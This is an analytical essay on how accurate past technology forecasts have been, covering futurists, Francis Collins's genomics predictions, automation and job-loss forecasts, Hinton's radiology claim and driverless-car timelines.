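### What Luu thinks separates good predictors from bad

Luu took Kurzweil and several others from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and none of them did well. The business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10% for a 1998 book. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% for the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read. Luu considered Alvin Toffler (*Future Shock*) and John Naisbitt (*Megatrends*) mostly too vague to score. Three others had made few predictions that were already due, and Luu found hardly any of those correct.

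Since the list contained no good predictors, Luu added some from memory. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about software and the internet, mostly for the next five to ten years, and Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. Internal memos by Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives in the 1990s gave no clear dates, but Luu thinks they predicted the internet's importance with uncanny accuracy.

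Luu thinks the poor predictors applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. Dixon correctly foresaw that telephone lines would become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread. Yegge and the Microsoft executives knew their subjects in detail and examined their past mistakes. When Yegge read Luu's review of his predictions, he thought readers were scoring him too generously. Professional futurists tend to score themselves too generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, one reports that he judged 88% of his own forecasts correct or essentially correct.

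Luu's explanation is plausible, and he says it largely agrees with Philip Tetlock's research on forecasters. However, his data can't establish it. He chose the successful predictors because he remembered them as successful, a potential bias he acknowledges, though he doubts that Yegge was merely lucky, because Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. A test would have to select people for their deep knowledge before knowing their results, and include those who failed. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, for example, was as well informed as his colleagues had been in the 1990s, yet said the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share. The older American predictions that Wise studied showed no advantage for specialists.

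Caplan doesn't fit the pattern either. He mostly waits for someone to take an extreme position and then bets against it. This is a good way to win bets, but as Luu notes, someone using it will never predict a large change until the change is already very likely.

### Arb Research and three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, came to a more favourable view of futurists from different evidence. Sceptics of long-range forecasting had asked how well past thinkers did if they weren't chosen because they were famous for being right. Karnofsky asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they owe their fame to their fiction. Arb used only their non-fiction and could obtain about a third of it in digital form.

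Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judged the three writers' performance not great but not terrible. The table uses Karnofsky's counts, from *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, for predictions with horizons of 30 years or more. Arb had to estimate the horizon for most of these predictions because the writers gave no date.

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Effects on economy or culture |
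|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein all did better at predicting what technology could do than how it would interact with the economy or culture, as Wise also found. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how surprising it was at the time. On the hardest ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein only 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to read documents. But he wrongly expected that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground.

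Karnofsky concludes that the three were collectively "mediocre" but far from hopeless, and that Asimov was impressive. He adds that they were guessing casually, while today's forecasters of advanced AI state probabilities and spend thousands of hours on evidence and counterarguments. He argues that the new forecasts are good enough to take seriously even if they are no better than Asimov's.

### The dispute between Karnofsky and Luu

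Luu accuses Karnofsky of "rounding up", the same fault he finds in Kurzweil. He objects partly that Karnofsky's percentages leave out every prediction Arb marked as ambiguous or a near miss, although a near miss is still a miss. He is right, but the effect is limited. If all of those predictions count as misses, which is harsher than Luu proposes, Asimov falls to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Luu accepts that the three remain well ahead of the futurists he graded.

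Luu's complaint about vague wording is more damaging. Arb marked as "unambiguously right" a prediction that computers "may well" be used to foster human creativity, and a passage about professional sport that is mostly questions. Luu would have scored neither, because no outcome could prove them wrong. Arb itself says that the predictions were usually very vague. The hit rates of 32% to 47% are therefore not comparable with those of forecasters who give a date and a number. Arb's more lenient grading probably explains some of the gap between these writers' scores and those of Luu's futurists.

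They also disagree about Kurzweil, whose record Karnofsky rates between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that the 2019 percentages add up all the volunteers' ratings, although some volunteers skipped statements. Averaging the grades for each statement and rounding to the nearest point on the scale leaves only 3 of the 105 statements as "true". *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* removed nine volunteers with substantial gaps, and the result didn't change. The choice of rule mattered more. Luu's rule gives 3 true statements, but there are 6 if the median grade must be "true", 8 if the average must be below 2, and 14 if "true" need only be the most common grade. Kurzweil's 20-year record is poor under all of these rules, so "fine" is too generous, but Luu's 3% is the lowest of several defensible figures.

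Luu also doubts that modern methods help as much as Karnofsky believes, since attaching probabilities to a forecast adds little if its main inputs are guesses. His example was a report on AI timelines that Karnofsky relied on, whose result depends heavily on the future price of computing. Luu initially treated a nearly 900-fold difference in computing as sixfold, and corrected the error after readers pointed it out. His general objection still stands, but it applies to particular inputs and would have to be argued for each forecast.

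Karnofsky's best point also holds up. He accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but rejects the claim that they could not make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

Karnofsky admits that he has no clear benchmark for a good score, and Luu's percentages have none either. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, but when readers asked how he had worked out the chance rate, nobody could give a figure. One reader suggested getting a baseline by asking non-experts which of a futurist's new predictions they believe, then comparing the two records ten years later.

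## Case histories: predictions about the human body

Unlike Kurzweil, who wrote about life expectancy as an outsider to medicine, Francis Collins is a physician and geneticist. He directed the US National Human Genome Research Institute from 1993 to 2008 and led the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. Between 1999 and 2001 he predicted what the project would do for patients by 2010 and 2020. In 2010 he judged that his predictions for that year had come true, but in 2019 two critics judged that the ideas behind them had failed.

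### What Collins predicted for 2010 and 2020

The most detailed prediction comes from *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, a lecture to Massachusetts doctors in which Collins (1999) imagined a medical appointment in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, can choose from 25 genetic tests and takes only the 15 for illnesses that doctors know how to prevent. He learns that his risk of lung cancer is six times the average, his risk of colon cancer four times and his risk of coronary artery disease 2.5 times. His doctor prescribes drugs matched to his genes, which bring his heart risk down to normal, and plans yearly colonoscopies from age 45. John decides to give up smoking because of the lung cancer result.

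Collins based this mostly on improvements in measurement. The genome project was ahead of schedule, and the capacity of DNA chips, which detect many genetic variants at once, was doubling about every two years. Researchers who had needed years to find a disease gene could sometimes do it in weeks. But most of the genes they had found had strong effects and caused rare diseases or unusually heritable forms of common ones. Collins acknowledged that diabetes, heart disease and most common cancers, in which many genes each have a small effect, would require more powerful methods. John's results depended on those methods working by 2010.

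Other versions of this prediction were just as bold. Collins and McKusick (2001) wrote in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* that genetic prediction of disease risk and drug response "will reach the medical mainstream in the next decade or so". According to Harvard Magazine (2001), Collins told an audience in February 2001 that scientists would understand the genetic basis of most diseases by 2010. In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, an adapted version of the 2001 article, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian expected predictive tests for "many common conditions" by 2010.

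They also predicted that by 2020 doctors would routinely use genetics to predict how patients would respond to many drugs. "Designer drugs" would be reaching the market for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness, and a molecular fingerprint of each tumour would guide its treatment. Coghill reported for the news service BioWorld that Collins hoped the 2020 date for designer drugs would prove too conservative.

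### How Collins scored himself

In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) reproduced six predictions for 2010 from an old slide and wrote that all of them "have come true, with some caveats". The table groups them by type of claim.

| Prediction for 2010 | Kind of claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions | Capability | True |
| Ways to reduce the risk for several of these | Capability | True |
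| Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine | Adoption | Doubtful |
| Genetic testing of embryos before implantation widely available, and its limits debated | Adoption | True by Collins's account |
| A US ban on genetic discrimination | Law | True for health insurance and employment |
| Access to genetic medicine still unequal | No change | True |

None of the predictions on the slide is an effect claim, such as a prediction that people will be healthier. Some were also easy to get right, because tests for inherited breast and colon cancer already existed in 2001 and few people would have expected equal access.

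The third prediction is hard to score because "many" and "begin" set no threshold. Eleven years after the deadline, the genetics researcher Laura Hercher told the trade magazine GEN that doctors were still uncomfortable interpreting genetic information. A national coalition that Collins had expected to train them closed in 2013 for lack of money.

The slide also leaves out the important word "common". It predicted tests for a dozen conditions, whereas the 2001 article predicted them for many common conditions. *Peas, flies, and your practice* (Mattera, 2001), a memo to doctors, predicted reliable tests for "at least a dozen common conditions". Only the slide's version came true. Robert Marion, a geneticist in New York, told HealthDay (2010) that doctors still could not predict who was at risk of coronary artery disease, hypertension, stroke or asthma.

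Collins's own article supports the same conclusion. He wrote that researchers had found only a small fraction of the inherited contribution to common diseases, so they clearly did not yet understand the genetic basis of most of these diseases. He also wrote that the genome project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals".

### Joyner and Paneth's verdict

The anaesthesiologist Joyner and the epidemiologist Paneth (2019) assessed the 1999 lecture instead of the slide. They also assessed Collins's remark in 2000 that "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" might come in another 15 or 20 years. They concluded that the foundations of precision medicine, which tailors prevention and treatment to a person's genes, were unsound.

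Joyner and Paneth's evidence bears directly on John's appointment. No researcher since 1999 had found a gene that raises the risk of lung cancer sixfold. Smoking raises it 20- to 100-fold, so John already had a good reason to stop. A meta-analysis of 18 studies did not support the idea that telling people their genetic risk changes their behaviour. Genetic scores added little to the usual ways of predicting heart disease. Trials found no benefit from using genes to set the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and a randomised trial found none from sequencing tumours to choose cancer treatments. Joyner and Paneth also found no effect of the genome project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health.

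The two sides disagree partly because they are judging different kinds of claim. Collins scored whether tests and interventions had become available, and they had. Joyner and Paneth scored whether health had improved, and Collins largely agreed that as of 2010 it had not changed much. But the predicted gene that would raise lung cancer risk sixfold was also a claim about capability, and it failed. By both sides' evidence, the capability claims came true for diseases in which one gene has a large effect and failed for most common diseases.

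Joyner and Paneth were too harsh in some respects. Life expectancy is a blunt measure, because it also depends on obesity, drug overdoses and much else, and a treatment for a rare disease would hardly change it. The 15 to 20 years that Collins allowed for transforming treatment had not quite passed. In the 1999 lecture he had also warned that new gene and drug therapies would generally need "many more years of intensive research". Joyner and Paneth also dismissed the new cystic fibrosis drugs as hugely expensive and only modestly effective. Nine months later, US regulators approved a three-drug combination that suits about 90% of patients and considerably improves their lung function.

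The predictions for 2020 also had mixed results. Jesse Salk, an oncologist and company head, told GEN that doctors routinely used molecular markers to choose cancer drugs but that the full vision had not been realised. Mary Relling, a hospital pharmacist, said that testing patients' genes before prescribing was still relatively rare. Sequencing has become routine for diagnosing rare genetic diseases, according to Scientific American's *A Vision for the Next Decade of Human Genomics Research*. For common diseases, researchers now combine many small genetic effects into a single risk score. A later review, *Human Molecular Genetics and Genomics*, describes these scores as useful for finding people at higher risk of heart disease and breast cancer, but calls for more rigorous testing, including of whether the scores improve patients' outcomes.

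### The 2002 report on converging technologies

*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report sponsored by the US government, went much further than Collins. It came from a National Science Foundation symposium in December 2001 on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Its summary listed benefits that the participants thought could arrive in 10 to 20 years, or about 2012 to 2022. *Carried Away with Convergence*, a hostile 2003 review in The New Atlantis, picked out some of the most extravagant ideas elsewhere in the report. The table covers the main expectations for bodies and brains from both.

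| Expectation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fast, direct links between brains and machines | Rare, and mostly for people with severe disabilities |
| Brain-to-brain interaction | Laboratory demonstrations with very simple signals |
| Wearable sensors that track a person's health | Common, for instance in smartwatches |
| A "Communicator" that removes barriers of language, distance and disability | Largely here for language and distance, through phones and translation software |
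| Sight for blind people, walking for lame people | Possible for some people with particular conditions |
| Bodies more resistant to ageing | No proven treatment |
| Minds copied into hardware, or a mathematics doctorate "with one click" | Neither exists |

The clearest successes are devices that stay outside the body. The report's contributors hoped to connect machines to the nervous system, but the phone turned out to be a good enough way to reach information and other people without surgery.

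The number of people with brain implants depends on what we count. About a million people have cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, and well over 100,000 have electrodes deep in the brain that ease Parkinson's disease and similar disorders. Surgeons were already fitting both before the report came out. Implants that read brain signals, so that a paralysed person can move a cursor or produce speech, are the closest match to what the report described. Probably no more than a few hundred people have ever had one, even with the recent trials by Neuralink and other companies. The adoption claim therefore failed by a wide margin, though the basic capability exists. (The RAND panels of 1964, which gave even odds of a direct link between brain and computer to extend intelligence by 2010 or 2020, were also too early.)

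At the halfway point, the National Academies' *Human Performance Modification* (2012) had already suggested this. It described neural implants as "rather crude" and said how the brain works was still largely unknown. It identified therapy for existing disabilities as the most promising application, and suggested that researchers might find a more biological kind of interface within 20 years. Ten years after the first forecast, the estimated wait was again up to 20 years.

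The report's contributors wrote separately, so it would be unfair to treat the whole report as one forecast. Some claimed only that a thing was possible. Warren Robinett, who discussed running a human mind on a computer, concluded that "it could be done", a claim with no deadline. Other promises were already partly true. One contributor foresaw children for infertile couples, but in vitro fertilisation had been helping some of them have children since 1978.

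### Gene therapy and longer lives

Gene therapy treats a disease by adding, replacing or altering genes in a patient's cells. Collins predicted that by 2010 it would succeed for a few conditions. He knew the field was in trouble, since he and his colleagues wrote in 2001 that it had suffered a series of disappointments and still needed safer ways to carry genes into the body.

GEN judged in 2021 that this prediction had come true "just a little later than he expected", and cited the first two US approvals, for an inherited form of blindness in 2017 and for spinal muscular atrophy in 2019. But the first of these came seven years late, which is a long delay for a ten-year forecast, and the tolerance window that Mullins used would have closed in 2013. European regulators did approve a gene therapy within that window, in 2012, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism, but its maker withdrew it five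 years later because almost nobody had used it. The prediction was roughly on time if "succeed" means good results in a small trial, since patients with the same inherited blindness had gained some vision by 2008, but it was late if the word means treatments that patients can get.

Progress has since sped up. US regulators have approved more than a dozen gene therapies, nearly all for rare diseases. One of them, approved in December 2023 for sickle cell disease, uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which researchers developed only in 2012. GEN points out that Collins's forecasts, which ran to 2040, did not mention gene editing. He was too optimistic about the first date in his forecasts, and he missed the technique that may matter most by 2040. Joyner and Paneth reported that researchers had largely abandoned the original hope for common diseases.

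The US genome institute has since made new predictions for 2030, which Scientific American reprinted. They include cures that modify the genome for "dozens of genetic diseases". At the present rate of approvals this looks possible, if "cure" includes treatments whose effects may fade.

Predictions about lifespan have done worse. At a 2001 conference in Lyon, Collins predicted an average lifespan of 90 years by 2030, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions*. Harvard Magazine reported a weaker version from the same month, that the human life span "ought to increase" by then. The deadline is still four years away, and the 29-year horizon is far longer than ten years. But US life expectancy rose only from about 77 years in 2000 to 79 in 2024, so it would have to rise another 11 years by 2030. Even in Japan, life expectancy is only about 84.

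In a talk reported by Cardiology Online (2002), a cardiologist named Roberts went further than Kurzweil. He noted that the average lifespan had grown from 36 years to 80 during the twentieth century, and predicted that personalised medicine based on gene therapy would help to double it again by 2100. As with Kurzweil's forecast, the past trend is a poor guide, because much of the gain came from preventing early deaths. An average lifespan of 160 would require people to live far longer than anyone ever has, and no gene therapy has come close to achieving that.

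Collins also predicted that by 2030 scientists would have catalogued the genes involved in human ageing and would be running trials to extend life. Leonard Guarente, a biologist who studies ageing and co-founded a supplement company, told GEN that this prediction was safe and on track. It is safe because trials can be under way even if none of them extends life.

### The cost of reading a genome

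Collins badly underestimated how quickly sequencing would become cheaper. Around 2000 he predicted that reading one person's genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030. The sequencing company Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014, and in 2020 the company MGI announced a $100 genome.

His date implied that the cost of sequencing a human genome would halve about every 19 months, not far from the two-year doubling he had seen in DNA chips. *A genome story*, a 2010 commentary by Collins, put the cost of the first genome at about $400 million. Reaching $1,000 from there takes between 18 and 19 halvings, which his date spread over 30 years. On Illumina's figure, the fall took 14 years, or one halving every nine months. The exact rate is uncertain, because the first genome included work that later ones did not have to repeat.

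By 2010 Collins had a much better forecast. Sequencing then cost $9,500 per genome, after falling roughly 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, and he expected the cost to drop below $1,000 in three to five years. Continuing the past decade's trend would have given a date in late 2012, so he allowed for some slowing. Illumina's announcement came within his range. His former institute, which includes more overheads in its estimates, still put the cost somewhat above $1,000 at the end of 2015, which would make his forecast slightly too early. By both measures, the cost fell below $1,000 more than a decade before 2030.

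The institute's staff foresaw the fall in sequencing costs well before 2010. In 2004 they began to fund research into new sequencing methods under the name "$1,000 genome", and hoped to reach that price in about ten years. Funding the research probably helped their forecast come true, but money alone can't explain their accuracy, since governments also funded gene therapy and forecasts about it were less accurate.

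The Archon Genomics XPrize offered $10 million to teams that could sequence the genomes of 100 centenarians to a medical standard. *How will gene sequencing transform medicine?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) reports that the organisers cancelled the competition in 2013 because sequencing was becoming cheaper and faster without their help.

The medical uses of sequencing did not advance as fast as its price fell. In 2002 Roberts expected that within five to ten years a patient's entire genome would be available to guide treatment. By April 2010, according to Collins, researchers had released the complete genomes of 13 people. Many more people could afford sequencing a few years later, but James Evans of the American College of Medical Genetics told HealthDay that it would be the first medical test certain to give everybody an abnormal result. Doctors would then have to work out which abnormalities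 mattered.

Collins explained the disappointments of 2010 with what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate the long-term ones. His own record fits this only in part, because over the first 15 years he underestimated sequencing but overestimated genetic prediction of common diseases. A forecast's accuracy seems to have depended more on whether it concerned measurement or treatment than on its time horizon.

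### Why treatments came later than measurements

The predictions about common diseases went wrong mainly because of biological complexity, which better sequencing revealed but did not reduce. In 2001 Collins and colleagues reported that researchers expected five to ten genes, "and perhaps more", to be involved in diabetes. By 2019 researchers had linked diabetes and other common diseases to many hundreds of variants each, and together these still explained only a small part of the variation in who falls ill.

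Even when the cause of a disease is known, a treatment may not follow quickly. Collins's laboratory and several others found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, after years of work that cost about $50 million. By 2010, he wrote, a good graduate student could have done the same in a few days. The drug combination that helps most patients arrived in 2019, 30 years after the gene was found. This matters for claims that AI will compress decades of biological progress into a few years, because the easiest stage to speed up here would have been finding the gene.

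Trials take years, and better instruments can't remove that delay. To show that a test at 23 prevents heart attacks at 50, researchers have to follow people for decades or rely on indirect signs. The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention anticipated this problem. In a reply to the 1999 lecture, it noted that Collins's scenario needed certain types of data by 2010 but that there was little investment in the studies that could supply them.

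Regulation is harder to separate from the other causes. It slowed gene therapy after a volunteer died in a 1999 trial and US authorities stopped several studies, but they stopped them because the treatment was dangerous. Looser rules would not have made the warfarin tests useful. Other obstacles held back some tests that regulators already allowed. Relling told GEN that insurers often did not reimburse the genetic tests that guide prescribing, and that many clinicians did not know how to act on the results. Engineers improving a sequencing machine faced few of these obstacles, since they could measure their results within days and sell the machine to laboratories without a clinical trial.

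A treatment can be developed quickly when a single genetic fault drives a disease. Researchers discovered in 2007 that some lung cancers depend on a rearranged gene called ALK, and US regulators approved the drug crizotinib to treat them in 2011. About three-quarters of patients with the fault responded, according to Collins, but only about 5% of people with lung cancer have it.

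## Case histories: predictions about work and the economy

Whether a new medical capability improves health depends on trials and biology. Similarly, how a machine that can do a worker's task affects employment depends on employers, who have to buy it and reorganise work around it, and on customers, who may want more of a product once it gets cheaper. Forecasts of mass job losses have often ignored how employers and customers respond.

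### The automation alarm of 1964

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about computers, weapons and civil rights. Most of it concerned jobs. The committee argued that computers and self-regulating machines together formed a system of "almost unlimited productive capacity" that needed less and less human labour. It wanted the government to give every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked.

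The committee relied on recent figures. Unemployment had stayed at 5.5% or more during the 1960s, and output per hour had risen by over 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963. By its count, private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957–62 through its own efforts. It wrote that if automation also spread through services, there would be "no significant job creation" in the private sector "in coming years". The committee refused to say how fast this would happen, so the forecast has no deadline.

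Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to assess the same fears for the decade ahead. Its 14 members included union leaders, company heads and the economist Robert Solow. In its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission blamed unemployment on weak demand. It reasoned that unemployment rises unless total output grows as fast as the labour force and output per hour combined, less any fall in working hours. Output growth had slowed from 5.2% a year in 1947–53 to 2.4% in 1953–60, and unemployment had risen. Growth then recovered to more than 4.5%, and by the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen from 5.6% to 4.1%, even though automation had continued. The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and thought a sharp break in technical progress unlikely within the decade.

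The commission had the easier task because it reported nearly two years later, when unemployment was already falling, but its forecast was also much more exact. At its request, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that 88.7 million people would have jobs in 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964. According to the Bureau's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1944 to date*, which excludes workers under 16, employment rose by 16.5 million, from 69.3 million to 85.8 million. Private payrolls alone grew from about 49 million to about 62 million. The committee had also warned that discouraged people were leaving the labour force, which hid the true level of unemployment, but the share of the population working or looking for work rose from 58.7% to 61.2%.

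Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, puts the error in total employment at 3.2%. Some of this accuracy was luck. The projection assumed 3% unemployment, which implies a labour force of about 91.4 million. In 1975 the labour force was 93.8 million, but a recession had raised unemployment to 8.5%, and the two errors largely cancelled. Neither group foresaw that productivity growth would slow. The committee expected it to speed up and the commission thought it might, but from about 1973 productivity grew at roughly half its earlier rate.

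The bureau also made projections for single occupations. Of the 76 that Rosenthal could check, 64 (84%) moved in the projected direction. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, this figure needs to be compared with a baseline, because most occupations grow when total employment grows by 31%, as it did between 1960 and 1975. In its projections for 1984–95, the bureau got the direction right for 252 of 348 occupations (72%). It projected a decline for only 39 of them, and at least 16 of those grew, so a forecaster who predicted growth for every occupation would have been right at least 245 times (70%).

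The sizes of the changes are better evidence of skill. The bureau projected that professional and technical jobs would grow by 73% between 1960 and 1975, which they did, and that farm jobs would fall by 38%, when they actually fell by 43%. It mostly extended post-war trends and adjusted them for technologies its analysts could already see.

These adjustments could go wrong when a technology arrived later than expected. In the 1970s many people expected a "cashless society", but Carey and Kasunic (1982) found that by 1980 there were many more jobs for cashiers and bank tellers than the bureau had projected ten years earlier.

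### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The best-known modern figure on automation comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning specialist, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation.

For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne took 702 occupations from a US government database that describes what each occupation involves, and matched them to employment figures for 2010. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they then labelled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about as 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable). An occupation got a 1 only if they thought existing computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data.

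To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne picked nine ratings from the database that measure skills that were hard to automate. Three concern perception and handling objects (such as finger dexterity), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts) and four concern social skill (such as negotiation). They fitted a statistical model to the ratings and labels of the 70 occupations, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 was automatable. They called anything above 0.7 high risk and anything below 0.3 low risk. High-risk occupations made up 47% of employment, medium-risk ones 19% and low-risk ones 33%.

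The researchers tested the model by training it on half of their labels and using it to predict the rest. It scored 0.894, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This good score shows only that they had labelled occupations consistently. If they were wrong about what computers could do, an accurate model would reproduce their mistakes.

The 47% is therefore a claim about whether technology could automate whole occupations, with a very loose date. The jobs are "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which means about 2023 to 2033. Frey and Osborne say they do not try to forecast how the mix of occupations will change, and they leave out any new work that technology might create. But they also write that most transport and logistics workers, and most office support staff, are "likely to be substituted by computer capital", and they suggest reading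 the probabilities as a rough timeline, so readers had some reason to take the paper as a forecast of job losses. Five years later, in *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) summarised their finding as 47% of US jobs being "at risk of automation", without giving a period.

Estimates of this kind also depend heavily on whether they treat each occupation as a single unit. In 2016 the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used survey data on the tasks that individual workers did, and put the share of US jobs at high risk at only 9%. People with the same job title often do different things, and many of them have some tasks that are hard to automate. Both figures are estimates rather than observed outcomes, so comparing them doesn't show which one is right.

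### What happened to the occupations at risk

Michael Handel tested such predictions more directly in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. He tracked employment in 27 occupations that prominent works on automation had cited as examples of vulnerable jobs. The table shows some of them.

| Occupation | Change 1999–2009 | Change 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −41% |
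| Loan officers | +49% | −4% |
| Cashiers | +9% | +3% |
| Heavy truck drivers | −0.5% | +9% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +35% | +30% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +49% |
| All the cited occupations | +8.5% | +7.5% |
| All US jobs | +10.5% | +6.6% |

As a group, the supposedly vulnerable occupations grew slightly faster than overall employment. Telemarketers and programmers shrank most, but their decline was just as clear in the previous decade, before the advances that worried Frey and Osborne. Handel attributes much of the decline in such jobs to older computing and to moving work abroad.

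He compares these results with a "forecast" that 47% of jobs would disappear in 20 years, which is stronger than anything Frey and Osborne wrote. An occupation shrinking that fast would lose about a quarter of its jobs each decade. Only 15% of occupations, accounting for 9% of jobs, declined at that rate between 1999 and 2018. His evidence is good against an imminent collapse but weaker against the original claim, because his main period starts five years before Frey and Osborne's paper and ends 15 years before its later deadline. He also chose occupations that writers had mentioned rather than a sample of those the model rated as high risk.

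The paper also underestimated some advances. Frey and Osborne thought that occupations requiring high creative intelligence were unlikely to be automated in the coming decades, and observed that computers struggled even with social tasks conducted entirely in text. By the end of 2022, nine years later, anyone with a web browser could ask a program for an illustration or hold a long conversation with a chatbot. Artists and negotiators haven't necessarily lost their jobs, but two of the three obstacles to automation in the paper's model weakened much sooner than Frey and Osborne expected. The third, handling objects in untidy places, has weakened less.

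### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's prediction

Hinton predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that "it might be ten years". He also advised people to stop training radiologists and compared those already working to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He clearly implied that their jobs would disappear too.

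Image-reading software has spread quickly as a product. In 2025 the US regulator's list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Some of these tools work very well on a narrow task. In 2023 Lång and colleagues reported on a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 80,000 women, which compared AI-supported screening with the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. With AI support, a radiologist still looked at each scan, but the reading work fell by 44% and the screening found at least as many cancers.

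Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, perform procedures and decide which scan a patient needs, and the number of scans keeps growing as populations age. A saving of 44% is therefore less likely to remove many jobs than it would be if they only read a fixed number of scans. US training programmes offered a record number of radiology places in 2025, about 1,200, and hospitals had trouble filling vacancies. That year, researchers at the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute projected that the number of US radiologists would grow by about 26% by 2055 even without extra training places, while demand for imaging would grow by 17% to 27%, so they expected the shortage to persist. The pay and staffing figures quoted earlier are consistent with this, although employers with simple, repetitive scans can choose differently, as the Chinese clinic chain did when it cut its radiologists.

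Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a reasonable defence of his claim about AI's capabilities, but not of his advice to stop training radiologists. Radiologists in the United States train for five years or more after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the supply would have started to fall in about 2022, when hospitals needed more radiologists.

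### Driverless cars

Frey and Osborne expected transport to be in the first wave of automation, partly because a car could now store a detailed map of the whole road network. Company heads went further and gave dates for when transport would be automated.

| Speaker | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to experience driverless cars | 2017 | Partly true: selected residents of Phoenix began riding in 2017, with a safety driver |
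| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | A ride service using large numbers of cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | False: Ford gave up on its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides will be in autonomous cars | 2021 | False: almost none were |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Private car ownership will all but end in major US cities | 2025 | False |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | False: a small service opened in Austin in 2025, with safety monitors on board |

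Most of these predictions looked ahead five years or less. The speakers also had investors to attract, so their predictions may not match what their engineers believed. Brin's modest claim about what people could try was nearly right, but the claims about scale were wrong by enormous margins.

A 2016 prediction that paying passengers would ride in driverless cars in several large cities within ten years would have been correct. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and began charging for driverless rides across San Francisco in 2023. Passengers took about 14 million Waymo rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. In February 2026, the company reported over 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. The Chinese company Baidu reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in autumn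 2025.

The relevant comparison for Zimmer's prediction is with human drivers. Lyft arranged about 16 million rides a week in 2024, 40 times Waymo's weekly number in early 2026, and Uber is far larger than Lyft. Driverless trucks are further behind. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in May 2025, but within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

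A good map solved only part of the problem. Developers also had to make cars safe in rare situations that no map contains, and then convince regulators and the public that they had done so. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Robotaxi services also grow more slowly than downloadable software because each new city needs vehicles, depots and testing.

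### A forecast that the internet would not matter much

In the favourite example of an underestimate, AT&T reportedly asked the consultancy McKinsey in the early 1980s how many mobile phones would be in use by 2000, and McKinsey answered 900,000. The United States alone had more than 100 million subscribers by then. The usual source is an October 1999 article in The Economist, which cites no document and gives the figure for the whole world. Many later versions apply it to the United States. As far as is publicly known, nobody has produced the original report. The forecast may well be real, but we can't score it without knowing what McKinsey assumed or whether it gave a range.

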